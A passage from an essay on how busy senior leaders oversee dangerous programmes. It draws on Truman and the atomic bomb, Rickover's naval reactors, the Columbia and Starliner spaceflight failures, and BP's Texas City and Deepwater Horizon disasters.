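Wellerstein argues that Truman meant what he wrote. He thinks Stimson, anxious to save Kyoto, contrasted a civilian city with a military one so sharply that Truman took Hiroshima to be something like a base. In May Stimson had also told Truman that the rule of sparing civilians should apply to new weapons as far as possible, which Truman could have mistaken for a description of the plan. The Publishers Weekly review of Wellerstein's book, *The Most Awful Responsibility*, adds that Stimson's notes of his briefings never record him telling the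 president that civilians would die, and that a sample announcement shown to Truman named "Nagasaki Naval Base" as the target.

Wellerstein also doubts that Truman expected two bombs within days of each other. The telegram that Stimson showed Truman on 24 July gave readiness dates of about 6 August for the first bomb "of tested type" and about 24 August for the second. It left out the uranium bomb, which needed no full test and would be ready at nearly the same time as the first of these. The dates were reasonable, but a reader who didn't know there were two designs would have expected only one bomb in early August.

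Other historians read the same papers differently. Burr (2005) summarises several of their views in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*. Barton Bernstein and Richard Frank think that Truman either failed to grasp the bomb's power or deceived himself about the targets. Robert Norris, who wrote a biography of Groves, describes Truman's decision as one "not to override previous plans". Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin have argued that Truman made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare. According to Shepherd Express' *Truman and the Bomb*, D. M. Giangreco maintains that Truman knew more about the project before he became president than he let on.

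One exchange counts against the idea that Truman simply misunderstood. On 6 June Stimson told him that he did not want the United States to outdo Hitler in atrocities, but also that he feared ordinary bombing would leave no undamaged place in Japan for the new weapon to "show its strength". Truman laughed and said he understood. If he did, he had a strong hint that the bomb was meant for an intact city. Stimson wrote in his diary that there was no time for the rest of his agenda.

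Wellerstein's account fits the July diary and what Truman did in August, but a diary cannot show whether Truman was misinformed or comforting himself. Either way, he had not asked how many people lived in Hiroshima. When he learned the results, he took back control with a single instruction. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves told Marshall that the next bomb would be ready ahead of schedule. Marshall wrote on the memo that nobody was to release the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that day that he had stopped the atomic bombing because the thought of killing another 100,000 people was too horrible.

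This took very little of Truman's time, because he reserved one clearly defined decision for himself instead of trying to follow the project. Stimson had done much the same with Kyoto. Neither man needed a technical education to do this, though both did it late.

### Rickover's reactors

Hyman Rickover also answered to people who could not follow the details, and he did so for 33 years. The navy sent him to Tennessee in 1946 to learn about reactors. By 1949 he headed both the navy's nuclear propulsion office and the naval reactors branch of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over Groves's plants. He could write a request as a navy officer and approve it as a commission official. If a superior on one side tried to stop him, he could appeal to superiors on the other. The first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in January 1955.

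Rickover arranged to get information by several routes. The captains of nuclear ships wrote to him personally about their reactors. His representatives at the shipyards and laboratories reported straight to him, without going through the site managers. Typists at his headquarters made an extra copy of each draft letter, which he reviewed to see what his engineers were telling contractors before the letters went out. He also sailed on the first sea trials of most of the nuclear ships.

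By the early 1980s the navy had about 130 nuclear-powered ships. If each captain wrote to Rickover once a month and each letter took ten minutes to read, he would have spent five hours a week on the letters alone. A chief executive with six equal priorities has less time than that for each one.

Rickover personally interviewed the officers who applied to serve in nuclear ships, well over ten thousand of them. One was Jimmy Carter, the future president, who recalled that Rickover asked whether he had always done his best at the naval academy and, when Carter said no, asked why not. Rickover could be rude and arbitrary in these interviews, but they gave him a say in who operated each reactor and showed every officer that he took the choice seriously.

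He also refused to leave technical judgement to contractors. They proposed designs, materials and procedures, but his own engineers examined the proposals and headquarters decided. In a 1981 speech at Columbia University, he argued that subordinates won't think details important if the person in charge doesn't. He distrusted management information systems, which he thought could cut a senior official off from the work.

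### The safety record

The US Navy reports that its nuclear ships have run for more than 7,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year) and travelled more than 160 million miles without a reactor accident, under both Rickover and his successors. This record gives limited information about such a rare event. If accidents happened on average once in 2,300 reactor-years, a fleet would still have about a 5 per cent chance of running for 7,000 without one. Civilian power reactors have had five severe meltdowns, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 20,000 reactor-years. At that rate, the navy would have had about a one in six chance of having no accidents.

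Comparisons with other military programmes are more informative. The Soviet navy also ran a large fleet of nuclear submarines, and reactor accidents killed men aboard the *K-19* in 1961 and the *K-27* in 1968. An explosion during refuelling killed ten more at the *K-431* in 1985. In the US Army's small-reactor programme, an accident at the SL-1 reactor in Idaho killed its three operators in January 1961. The gap in safety is hard to attribute to luck, but it cannot all be Rickover's doing, because the Soviet boats also differed in design and in the pressure on the yards that built them.

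The navy's count also covers only reactors, so it omits the loss of the submarine *Thresher*, which sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard. The navy concluded that a pipe had probably failed and flooded the engine room, and that the reactor had then shut down as designed, leaving the boat without the power to surface. Rickover's staff later shortened the procedure for restarting a reactor. A full-time head protects the programme itself, but someone else has to consider how the programme affects everything outside it.

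### Keeping the job after the man

Rickover left on 31 January 1982, aged 82. President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344 (Reagan Library, 1982), effective the next day, which turned Rickover's personal arrangements into rules. Under the order, one director, with a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, heads the units in both the navy and the Department of Energy, the commission's successor. The term is eight years, the president must approve the appointment, and an officer who takes the post is nominated for the rank of admiral.

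The director is responsible for design, training, maintenance and reactor safety, and has a say in choosing the people who supervise and operate the reactors. The director reports directly to the head of the navy's uniformed service and has direct access to the secretaries of the navy and of energy. Neither secretary can end the director's term without the other's agreement. Congress re-enacted these arrangements in December 2025, and the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025) keeps them in force "until changed by law".

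An eight-year term is long enough for a director to see the consequences of early decisions and to outlast most of the officials who might press for a short cut. It also prevents another tenure as long as Rickover's 33 years. The record has continued under several directors since 1982, which is the best evidence that the system did not depend wholly on him. The inquiry into the loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* later cited Naval Reactors as an example for NASA.

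### The case against a full-time head

The strongest objection to a full-time head is that top leaders come to depend on that person. Someone who works on a programme every day soon knows far more about it than anyone above, and so gains what Aghion and Tirole call real authority over it. Groves tried to keep a report from the secretary of war and left him with a false picture of the target. Rickover served under eight presidents and more than a dozen navy secretaries, each of whom arrived knowing less about reactors than he did.

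Rickover was also hard to remove. Navy boards twice passed him over for promotion to rear admiral, but allies in Congress helped to reverse the decision in 1953. They later helped him to stay on, two years at a time, long past the normal retirement age, until the navy secretary John Lehman refused another extension in 1981. In 1985 Lehman censured him for accepting gifts worth about $67,000 over many years from General Dynamics, a shipbuilder whose work Rickover supervised. Rickover said the gifts had never influenced him, but they showed that he had been subject to little oversight himself.

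Not every programme with a full-time head would get the support these two had. The bomb cost about $2 billion at wartime prices, and Groves's bluff that he would go to the president worked because it was believable. Rickover benefited from the Cold War and had friends on the committees that funded his ships. He was also responsible for only one kind of machine, for one customer. The head of a hazardous refinery unit or a small virus laboratory has to bargain for money with colleagues whose work brings in more revenue or votes, and having a full-time head does not increase a programme's budget.

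The argument for a full-time head is that somebody must know the programme's details, and a leader with a whole organisation to run cannot. A full-time head also removes the excuse that a warning was missed because the person in charge was busy with other work. Both programmes moved faster after the appointment, and the navy's reactors stayed safe for decades.

A superior who appoints a full-time head, however, still has to oversee that person. The superior has to choose someone with sound priorities, because a full-time head applies them to every detail. Groves's task was to produce a working bomb quickly, which gave him no reason to ask whether the president understood that the target was a city. The superior also has to decide which few decisions to keep, say so before the programme's progress settles them by default, and find a source of information other than the head.

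The 1982 order helps less with that last duty. It gives the director a way to reach the secretaries over the objections of other officials, but it gives an engineer who disagrees with the director no similar route. The director is also responsible for both building the reactors and the standards that make them safe. The civilian nuclear regulator and its advisory committee of experts review new naval reactor designs, so a secretary can consult people who do not work for the director. Someone in the secretary's office must still find time to ask them and read the answer.

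## The loss of the space shuttle Columbia

The space shuttle programme had a full-time head, Ron Dittemore, and NASA's headquarters had a safety chief who did not work for him. Even so, the shuttle *Columbia* broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, and its crew of seven died. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had broken open the front edge of its left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers saw the impact on film the next day and spent much of the 16-day flight trying to get a photograph of the damage. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reconstructed what happened to their requests, sometimes minute by minute.

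### Three requests for a photograph

In a later case study, NASA (2013) estimated that the main piece of foam was roughly two feet long and more than a foot wide, and that it hit the shuttle at a relative speed of over 400 miles an hour. The design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris, yet debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. The engineers who reviewed the launch films had never seen such a large piece strike so late in the climb, and no camera had a clear view of where it hit. On 17 January, the second day of the flight, the group's chairman, Bob Page, asked the shuttle manager Wayne Hale to get pictures of the wing in orbit, which only the military could take.

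Engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to assess the damage. Under the programme's procedures a senior manager should have taken charge of the team, but none did. The team's NASA co-chair, Rodney Rocha, e-mailed on 19 January to ask whether the astronauts would inspect the wing, and nobody replied. Two days later the whole team agreed it needed pictures. A contractor's manager passed this on by telephone to Lambert Austin, a senior shuttle manager, and Rocha e-mailed his superiors in the engineering department: "Can we petition (beg) for outside agency assistance?"

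By the next morning both Hale and Austin had spoken to defence officials, and the military had started looking for suitable equipment. Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, the senior managers in charge of the flight, then heard of it. She asked several colleagues, but not the Debris Assessment Team, whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, and they said no. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it. Ham later said she had not known that the Debris Assessment Team wanted pictures, although the board thinks Austin had probably told her that a contractor's engineers were behind one of the enquiries.

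The team took this as a refusal of its own request. A manager told the team's other co-chair that only a "mandatory need" would justify pictures, but the engineers could not prove such a need without them. Rocha wrote an e-mail calling the decision "bordering on irresponsible", printed it and showed it to a colleague, but never sent it. He told investigators that he had not wanted to bypass the chain of command.

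Pictures might have saved the crew. NASA calculated for the board that by working round the clock it could have launched the shuttle *Atlantis* in time to rescue them, if managers had known of the damage before the seventh day of the flight. Ham stopped the request on that day, 22 January, so only Page's request, on day two, left much time to act. The rescue would also have exposed a second crew to the same risk from foam.

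### From forty minutes to three

The programme's rules required the Mission Management Team to meet every day of a flight. It met five times in 16 days, on 17, 21, 24, 27 and 31 January, and did not meet over the holiday weekend just after the foam strike. The managers skipped about two-thirds of their required meetings, so they could have spent another hour on the foam. On 21 January they discussed it only after the shuttle's landing weight, a leaking water separator and a jammed camera.

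The engineers had meanwhile played down some of the danger themselves. They estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, which Boeing had tested on debris of up to 3 cubic inches, while the foam measured about 1,200 cubic inches. Crater predicted a gouge deeper than the heat-resistant tiles were thick, but the team discounted the result because the model had overestimated damage in the small tests. For the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, a similar calculation predicted a hole if the foam struck at more than 15 degrees, and on one possible path it struck at 21 degrees. The team reasoned that foam is lighter than the ice used in the original tests, and concluded that the panels would hold. Some members were uneasy, but nobody did further analysis.

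On 24 January the team reported to Don McCormack, who ran the engineering support room. So many engineers came that they lined the hallway. An hour later McCormack passed the findings on to Ham's team.

| Stage | Length | What it contained |
|---|---|---|
| Team's briefing to McCormack | 40 minutes, with slides | Five damage scenarios, an unknown point of impact, and a model used far outside its tested range |
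| McCormack's summary to the managers | About 3 minutes, without slides | "A lot of uncertainty", but no sign of a burn-through |
| Official minutes | | No mention of the foam |

Even the longest version was easy to misread. One slide had a title about the "conservatism" of the test data, and the warning that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the tests came only in its last lines. When McCormack spoke, Ham asked whether the damage meant anything more than replacing tiles after landing, and he agreed that it did not. According to the board, nobody asked a technical question.

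Mission control had told the crew the night before that there was "absolutely no concern for entry". A flight director mentioned the strike only so that a reporter's question would not surprise them.

Bob Daugherty, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre in Virginia, worried that heat entering the shuttle's wheel well would burst the tyres. He arranged simulated landings after hours because the managers had not asked for any. He sent his most alarming results only to his own managers and a few colleagues in Houston, and the reassuring ones to a wider group.

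### A date on a screensaver

Before Sean O'Keefe became head of NASA, he worked in the White House budget office, where he proposed a plan to bring the over-budget International Space Station under control. NASA had to show Congress and the White House that it could keep to a schedule. The test was the launch of Node 2, the section that would complete the station's American core, which was scheduled for 19 February 2004. To meet that date, NASA had to prepare and launch ten shuttle flights in under 16 months.

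Dittemore and the station's manager briefed O'Keefe each month, and typically more than half of their slides covered how many spare days remained before the Node 2 launch. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the launch date. To win back days, managers cut some testing, planned work through the winter holidays and arranged for a third shift. In December 2002 they told O'Keefe that the launch would most likely slip to between 19 March and 19 April, but the target stayed the same.

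In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank had hit one of *Atlantis*'s booster rockets. The film reviewers wanted to class this as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to resolve the problem before the next launch. Dittemore's managers instead assigned it as an "action" and let its deadline slip until after *Columbia*'s flight. The board found that NASA had classed every earlier known foam loss from that spot as an in-flight anomaly.

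The schedule also affected what Ham asked about. She had a role in managing the next launch, due in March. At the meeting on 21 January she said that nobody could do much about the foam during the flight, and that she was "really interested in" whether the argument for flying after the October strike had been good. She read the argument that morning and wrote to Dittemore, "Rationale was lousy then and still is". If others agreed, NASA might have to delay the next launch, and the schedule had no slack left.

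Senior managers denied undue schedule pressure, while staff described a great deal of it. The board sided with the staff, but concluded only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers handled the foam. That caution seems right, because managers had come to treat foam as a maintenance problem years before anyone chose the date, and Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist they trusted, kept assuring them that the damage would be minor. The schedule explains this belief less well than it explains why managers then focused their questions on the next flight.

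### What the Administrator knew

During the flight, two of the officials just below O'Keefe heard about the proposal to photograph the shuttle. On 22 January Bryan O'Connor, the headquarters safety chief, learned of a possible request to the military and said he would defer to the shuttle's managers. On 29 January William Readdy, who was in charge of human spaceflight, discussed an offer of help from the Defense Department. Because Ham's team had decided that the foam was not a safety problem, he accepted the offer only at low priority, and nobody took any pictures.

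The board's account of the flight does not mention anyone telling O'Keefe about the strike or the requests, but it does not rule it out. Anyone who did tell him would probably also have given him the reassurance that satisfied Readdy.

O'Keefe had enough time for the shuttle. He met with its manager every month and discussed its schedule down to the day. More time on the same agenda would only have told him more about the schedule for Node 2. The board found that the managers below him were not hearing their engineers, and his monthly questions gave them no obvious reason to start listening. Information failed to reach him partly because he had made the schedule a priority.

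### Apollo and Challenger

NASA's leaders had missed warnings before. In January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in their Apollo capsule during a ground test. A little over a year earlier Samuel Phillips, the general who directed the Apollo programme, had sent the capsule's builder, North American Aviation, a scathing review of its delays, costs and workmanship. James Webb, NASA's head at the time, did not know of the review until Senator Walter Mondale asked about it at a hearing after the fire.

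On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning because they feared that cold would stiffen the rubber seals in the boosters. Managers at NASA's Marshall centre in Alabama disputed the advice, and Thiokol's managers then overruled their own engineers. The Marshall managers did not tell the officials who gave final approval about the engineers' objection. *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. A presidential commission under William Rogers thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead had they known all the facts.

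In 1986 engineers objected to launching *Challenger*, and a rule that every objection must go to the top would have saved its crew. Such a rule might not have helped in 2003. By 27 January the engineers assessing *Columbia*'s damage had agreed that they could not show it endangered the flight. They had only an unanswered question and a request for a photograph, which are much easier to leave out of a three-minute summary than an objection.

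### Safety staff on the programme's payroll

The Apollo fire and the loss of Challenger each led to an attempt to set up independent safety oversight. After the fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, made up largely of outsiders, which could advise but not stop a launch. After Challenger, the Rogers commission called for a safety office that answered directly to the Administrator, with authority over safety work across the agency. NASA created the office in 1986, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that it lacked that authority. Safety staff at the space centres still got their funding from the programmes they were checking. Congress's auditors objected to this arrangement in 1990, but NASA did not change it.

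The board argued that a programme that buys its own safety services comes to "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them". The programme's manager also decides how much safety work to buy. A small safety staff cannot do its own analysis, so in a meeting it must either accept the engineers' figures or argue against people who know more. At the Johnson centre in Houston, one man represented the centre, the shuttle programme and headquarters on safety. Before each launch he organised a review for headquarters that covered his own work.

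During *Columbia*'s flight, the safety representatives attended the meetings but raised no challenge. The message about pictures reached O'Connor, who was outside the programme, but he handed the question back to the managers he was supposed to check. The channel had delivered the message, but O'Connor had no analysis of his own to set against the managers'.

In 2002 a task force had suggested a stronger remedy, an independent safety office that would hold one of three "keys" to each launch. NASA and the contractor would hold the other two, and the office could stop a launch by withholding its key.

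### What the board took from the Navy

The board cited Naval Reactors, the Navy's submarine safety programme and a non-profit corporation that checks rockets for the Air Force as better models. In all three, the people who set the technical requirements, and who alone could waive them, did not answer to the manager responsible for cost and schedule. Dittemore, the shuttle programme manager, was responsible for the requirements and waivers as well as cost and schedule.

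The shuttle programme had too many safety waivers for any Administrator to review personally. The shuttle had 4,222 listed hazards that could destroy it and kill the crew, and NASA had waived its own requirements for 3,233 of them. If each waiver took ten minutes to read, reading them all once would take about 540 hours, or almost nine weeks of a typical chief executive's working time. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without a review. The reviews therefore had to be done by someone without a launch date to meet.

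The board also praised Naval Reactors for practices that encouraged dissent, some of them close to Rickover's methods. Contractors sent it formal, peer-reviewed written recommendations, whereas NASA relied on slides. When nobody disagreed with a proposal, managers had to look for objections themselves. Since 1996 Naval Reactors had taught more than 5,000 of its people about the *Challenger* accident, and senior NASA managers had recently attended the 143rd session. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, O'Keefe had started an exchange with the Navy to compare safety practices.

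The comparison with reactors is limited because a reactor runs for years within known conditions, while the shuttle had spent only about three years in orbit in total, and each launch put it under extreme stress. The board's figures for rockets are also inconclusive. The Air Force launches that the corporation checked failed 2.9 per cent of the time, against 14.6 per cent for commercial launches, but the two groups probably differed in more than the checking.

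### Reforms and a test of them

Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that the board made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to be completed before the next flight. The board wanted an independent engineering authority to be responsible for the technical requirements, and separate funding for the headquarters safety office. It had no confidence that extra vigilance after an accident would last more than a few years. NASA set up an engineering and safety centre at Langley and gave engineers a line of authority separate from the programme managers. Crews began inspecting the heat shield in orbit on every flight.

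When *Discovery* flew in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle. In June 2006, before the next launch, O'Connor and NASA's chief engineer both formally recommended against flying until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Michael Griffin, O'Keefe's successor, overruled them, reasoning that a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the space station and that a long delay would crowd the later flights. The flight was safe, though that does not show that he judged the risk correctly. But the objection had reached the person with formal authority, in plain terms, before he decided. The shuttle flew until 2011 without losing another crew.

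### Starliner

In June 2024 Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the space station for a planned visit of eight to 14 days. Space and Defense's *NASA Releases Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation* recounts that the capsule lost some of its ability to manoeuvre on the way. In this case the doubts reached the head of the agency, and in August, after weeks of argument among engineers, the Administrator at the time, Bill Nelson, decided to bring the capsule back empty. The astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

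NASA's investigators were much less satisfied with the rest. Smithsonian Magazine quotes their finding of "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" alongside hardware failures and gaps in testing, which together posed unacceptable risks to the crew. Jared Isaacman, by then Administrator, released the report on 19 February 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* reports that he called the failures of decision-making and leadership the most troubling and traced mistakes back to the start of the programme.

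NASA did not at first class the flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category. Isaacman blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing in the programme and flights on schedule, ClickOrlando (2026) reports. The engineers and everyone above them knew about the thrusters, so the reluctance to use the label was a matter of priorities. Isaacman was judging his predecessors' decisions, which is easier than judging one's own. He promised changes of leadership and told staff that the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel would brief Congress within a week, according to NASASpaceflight (2026).

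## BP: the Texas City refinery and the Deepwater Horizon well

The shuttle programme had its own full-time head, whereas the chief executive of an oil company is responsible for hundreds of dangerous sites. An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people in March 2005. In April 2010 oil and gas burst out of BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded, killing 11 people on the drilling rig *Deepwater Horizon*. John Browne was chief executive at the time of the first accident. Tony Hayward, who succeeded him in 2007 and promised to concentrate on safety, was in charge at the time of the second.

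### Filling a tower for three hours

On the morning of 23 March 2005 operators at Texas City restarted a unit that makes ingredients for high-octane petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), they pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without drawing any off. Shortly after 1 p.m. the liquid was 158 feet deep, but the control room's screen showed about 8 feet. A separate high-level alarm did not sound. The liquid spilled into a pipe at the top of the tower, forced open the safety valves below and ran into a drum whose chimney opened straight to the air. It shot out of the chimney, evaporated and caught fire, probably from a pickup truck idling nearby. The explosion and fire killed 15 people, all contractors working in or near trailers that BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the drum, and injured another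 180.

EHS Today's *BP* (2005) reports that BP's own investigators attributed the overfilling to staff failing to follow established procedures. The operators did depart from the written procedure, but more than three-quarters of restarts in the previous five years had also taken the liquid above the gauge's range. Nobody had reported this, and managers had not looked for it in the computer records. Supervisors knew before the restart that the gauge was faulty. The operators had probably worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row. In 2002 engineers had proposed connecting the drum to a flare, which burns off escaping gas, but BP chose a cheaper option.

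### Why a good injury rate reassured the top

Engineers distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means preventing accidents that usually hurt one worker at a time, such as slips, falls and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing leaks, fires and explosions by keeping pipes sound, alarms working and pressures within limits. A site can be good at the first and bad at the second, because measures such as handrails and seat belts do not keep pipes from corroding.

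BP judged its refineries mainly by the injury rate, the number of recorded injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. The company counted a death the same as any other injury, whereas the official American figure excludes deaths. A site with 2,600 workers that had 30 injuries one year and 26 the next, three of them fatal, would report an improvement, from 1.15 to 1.0.

The injury rate appeals to busy executives because it is a single number that changes often enough to show a trend and can be compared between sites. Explosions are too rare to provide such a measure. A refinery's injury rate can improve for years while its equipment is neglected, as happened at Texas City. In 2004 the refinery's managers reported their best rate ever. That same year, three people died there, two of them when hot water and steam escaped from a pipe they were opening, and a ruptured pipe caused a fire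 that cost $30 million.

Better measures were available on site. The refinery counted its leaks, which rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. It also tracked the share of repairs and other fixes arising from process safety reviews that it had completed, which fell from 95 per cent to 79 per cent over the same two years. The refinery's process safety manager said the decline had begun after BP dropped this measure from the bonus formula in 2003. Cost-cutting then determined half of the site's bonus and safety a tenth, with the injury rate as the only measure of safety.

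### Warnings that reached London

BP acquired the refinery when it merged with the American company Amoco. In 1999 Browne set a target of cutting cash costs across the merged company by at least 25 per cent in three years. The head of refining and marketing told his managers to treat the figure as an order. The manager of another refinery thought the cut was unsafe after years of earlier cuts and refused to make all of it. Texas City made nearly the full 25 per cent cut by spending less on inspectors, maintenance, training and fire drills.

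The Chemical Safety Board traced a series of warnings over the following years.

| When | Warning | Who received it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | A study raised "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" | Refining executives in London | The head of refining declared a financial "crisis mode"; a second study, later that month, blamed spending cuts for the refinery's condition |
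| October 2004 | A presentation on the year's accidents, with photographs of the dead | The head of refining and marketing, and other senior executives | A campaign to make workers follow the rules |
| February 2005 | A briefing on a staff survey that described poor equipment, budget cuts and pressure to produce | Two refining vice-presidents | Praise for the site's efforts, and higher bonuses |
| 15 March 2005 | A safety plan predicted that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months" | Managers at the site | The explosion, eight days later |

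The executives responsible for refining therefore knew a great deal about the site, and had asked how it had got into such a state. Yet in late 2004 they asked for another 25 per cent cut in the next year's budget, and the refinery's manager won back less than half of the cut. BP's safety chief for refining told investigators that executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but had not done so because the injury rate was improving.

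Browne received a more favourable account. BP's policy required the head of each refinery to report to him on safety every year, but the refineries sent their reports to the staff of the head of refining. The staff combined them for the refining and marketing division, which wrote its own report for Browne. The 2004 version described "real advancements" in safety and left out all three of that year's major accidents at Texas City, and the deaths. The directors' committee on ethics and the environment relied on a similar compilation. Browne may well have heard of the deaths in other ways, but the report gave him no reason to ask about them.

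### The findings on Browne and the board

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded that neither BP's chief executive nor its directors had exercised effective oversight of safety. No director was responsible for checking the company's defences against major accidents. In a statement accompanying its report, the agency urged company boards to examine their process safety programmes in detail, and it told BP to appoint a director with expertise in the subject. Boeing's 737 MAX crashes later raised the question of whether shareholders can sue directors for failing to monitor safety.

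Months after the explosion, the agency had also persuaded BP to pay for an outside review of all five of its American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, led the review panel, which included Frank Bowman, a former head of Naval Reactors. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, found serious process safety problems at all five refineries. BP had mistaken a falling injury rate for evidence that its processes were safe, and it had no senior executive dedicated to process safety in refining. Head office had also overloaded refinery staff with well-meant safety initiatives. An executive who responds to every accident with a new programme may therefore leave staff less time for repairs.

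The Chemical Safety Board blamed cost-cutting directly, but the panel, whose terms of reference ruled out assigning blame for the explosion, could not tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from a safety project. Both findings could be right, because a chief executive who orders a 25 per cent cut everywhere leaves people further down to decide which repairs to refuse.

A Department of Energy summary (2007) reports the panel's view that senior executives either did not receive process safety information about individual refineries or did not respond to it effectively. At Texas City the refining executives failed to respond, and the annual reports left Browne with too little information. He did have time for causes he cared about, and had made BP known for taking climate change seriously. *Browne leadership lambasted over Texas safety lapses* (Foley, 2007) reports the panel's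 opinion that similar leadership on operational safety might have prevented many of the failings.

Browne did not dispute that BP needed to improve. "BP gets it and I get it, too," he told reporters, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*. He added that the company had been acting on many of the recommendations for a year or more (EHS Today, *Panel Finds BP Lacking in Safety Leadership*, 2007). He had already announced that he would retire early, and Hayward replaced him that May.

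### What Hayward promised and what he changed

Hayward had spent his career at BP and had run its exploration and production business. He promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. By his own account in *The Role of BP in the Deepwater Horizon Explosion and Oil Spill* (2010), the transcript of a House Energy and Commerce Committee hearing held during the spill, he set up and chaired a committee on operating risk and had the heads of the business divisions attend its regular meetings. He also said that BP had spent more than $14 billion on the condition of its plants in three years and had recruited thousands of engineers, some from the nuclear industry. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that safety was the first word he spoke to any audience at BP.

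Hayward was also trying to simplify the company. In September 2007 he told American staff that "assurance is killing us", meaning that too many people took part in each decision. According to one employee's notes, he thought layers of checking could increase risk, and that it was better to have deep technical competence where the work was done and individuals who answered for it. This is a reasonable worry, since people may check less carefully when they expect others to check after them. But Texas City had suffered because too few people outside the chain of command could insist on a repair, and Hayward's remedy relied on that chain.

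The evidence on Hayward's first three years is mixed. Between June 2007 and February 2010 federal inspectors cited BP's refineries for 760 of the most serious violations, 97 per cent of those recorded at American refineries. Hayward replied that most of them dated from problems in 2005 and 2006. That is plausible for old equipment, but it also suggests that much of the equipment still needed fixing. BP America had an ombudsman, the retired judge Stanley Sporkin, to whom workers could take safety complaints if they feared retaliation. His office was one of the few independent channels BP had, but the head of BP America told Congressman Bart Stupak that he hoped to improve the company's culture enough to close the office.

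### The last days of the Macondo well

BP leased the *Deepwater Horizon* from Transocean, which supplied most of the crew. By April 2010 the crew had found oil about 50 miles off Louisiana and were preparing to seal the well so another rig could return to it later. Steel pipe ran down the hole, with cement around the bottom to keep oil and gas out. Engineers had called the well a "nightmare well", and it had gone out of control in smaller ways four times in two months.

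BP's team then made several choices that saved time. It used six centralisers, devices that keep the pipe centred in the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it, although the contractor Halliburton had recommended 21. An official objected that fitting the rest would take ten hours. The team also chose a single long string of pipe, which was $7 million to $10 million cheaper than an alternative with an extra barrier against gas. It sent home the crew who could have tested the cement. Hayward pointed out that the long string was a common design in the Gulf, that regulators had approved it and that the engineers thought it would last better.

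On 20 April the rig's crew tested the seal by lowering the pressure in the well and watching whether it rose again. It rose because oil and gas were getting in. The crew accepted a mistaken explanation for the rise, declared the test a success and pumped in seawater to replace the heavy drilling fluid that was holding the oil and gas down. The well blew out that evening. The seabed device meant to shut it failed, and oil flowed for 87 days.

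President Obama appointed a commission to investigate, and in January 2011 it traced most of the mistakes to a failure of management at BP, Halliburton and Transocean. BP's engineers had repeatedly changed the plan for closing the well in its last days without formally assessing the risks. Neither BP nor Transocean had a standard procedure for interpreting the pressure test. Three days before the blowout, the manager in charge of the well wrote to his superior that there had been too many late changes, that he no longer knew what authority he had, and that the operation would not succeed if this continued.

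The commission did not find that anyone had knowingly traded lives for money, and Hayward told Congress that he had seen no evidence of it either. But the team members knew how many hours each shortcut saved, and nobody had to work out how much danger it added, so they never had to weigh the time saved against the danger.

### "Hundreds of wells a year"

Congressmen questioned Hayward for most of a day in June 2010, while the oil was still flowing. He said repeatedly that he had taken no part in the decisions on the well. When Michael Burgess, a Republican from Texas, asked whether a technical expert had advised him on the well, Hayward answered, "With respect, sir, we drill hundreds of wells a year all over the world." According to Democracy Now!, he also said that BP had hundreds of other wells in the Gulf alone.

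The defence is sound as a claim about time. If BP drilled 300 wells a year and Hayward gave each one an hour, he would have spent 300 hours, or almost five working weeks at the hours Porter and Nohria measured. An hour would have achieved little anyway, since the riskiest decisions on Macondo came in the well's last week. Hayward was a geologist by training and told the committee that he was not a cement engineer. A chief executive who overruled drilling teams on centralisers would probably make some wells more dangerous.

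But Hayward had heard about this well. He testified that the head of exploration and production would have told him in April that the team had found oil. Nobody told him about the gas, the lost tools or the four earlier losses of control. Henry Waxman, the committee's chairman, said its staff had read 30,000 pages of BP's documents and found no message to Hayward about the dangers of the well, and no briefing on it to the two executives directly below him. People at BP knew to tell their chief executive about a discovery at once, but were not in the habit of telling him when a well was in trouble.

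More hours on the reports Hayward was getting would not have helped him, because Macondo's troubles were not in them. A chief executive can change that without studying any wells. Hayward could have required that an engineer outside the drilling team approve the plan for closing any well with, say, two losses of control in a month. If one well in twenty met that test, the engineer would have had 15 to review in a year, and Hayward's committee could have spent an hour on each over a few meetings. The committee already summoned managers with safety problems to explain themselves.

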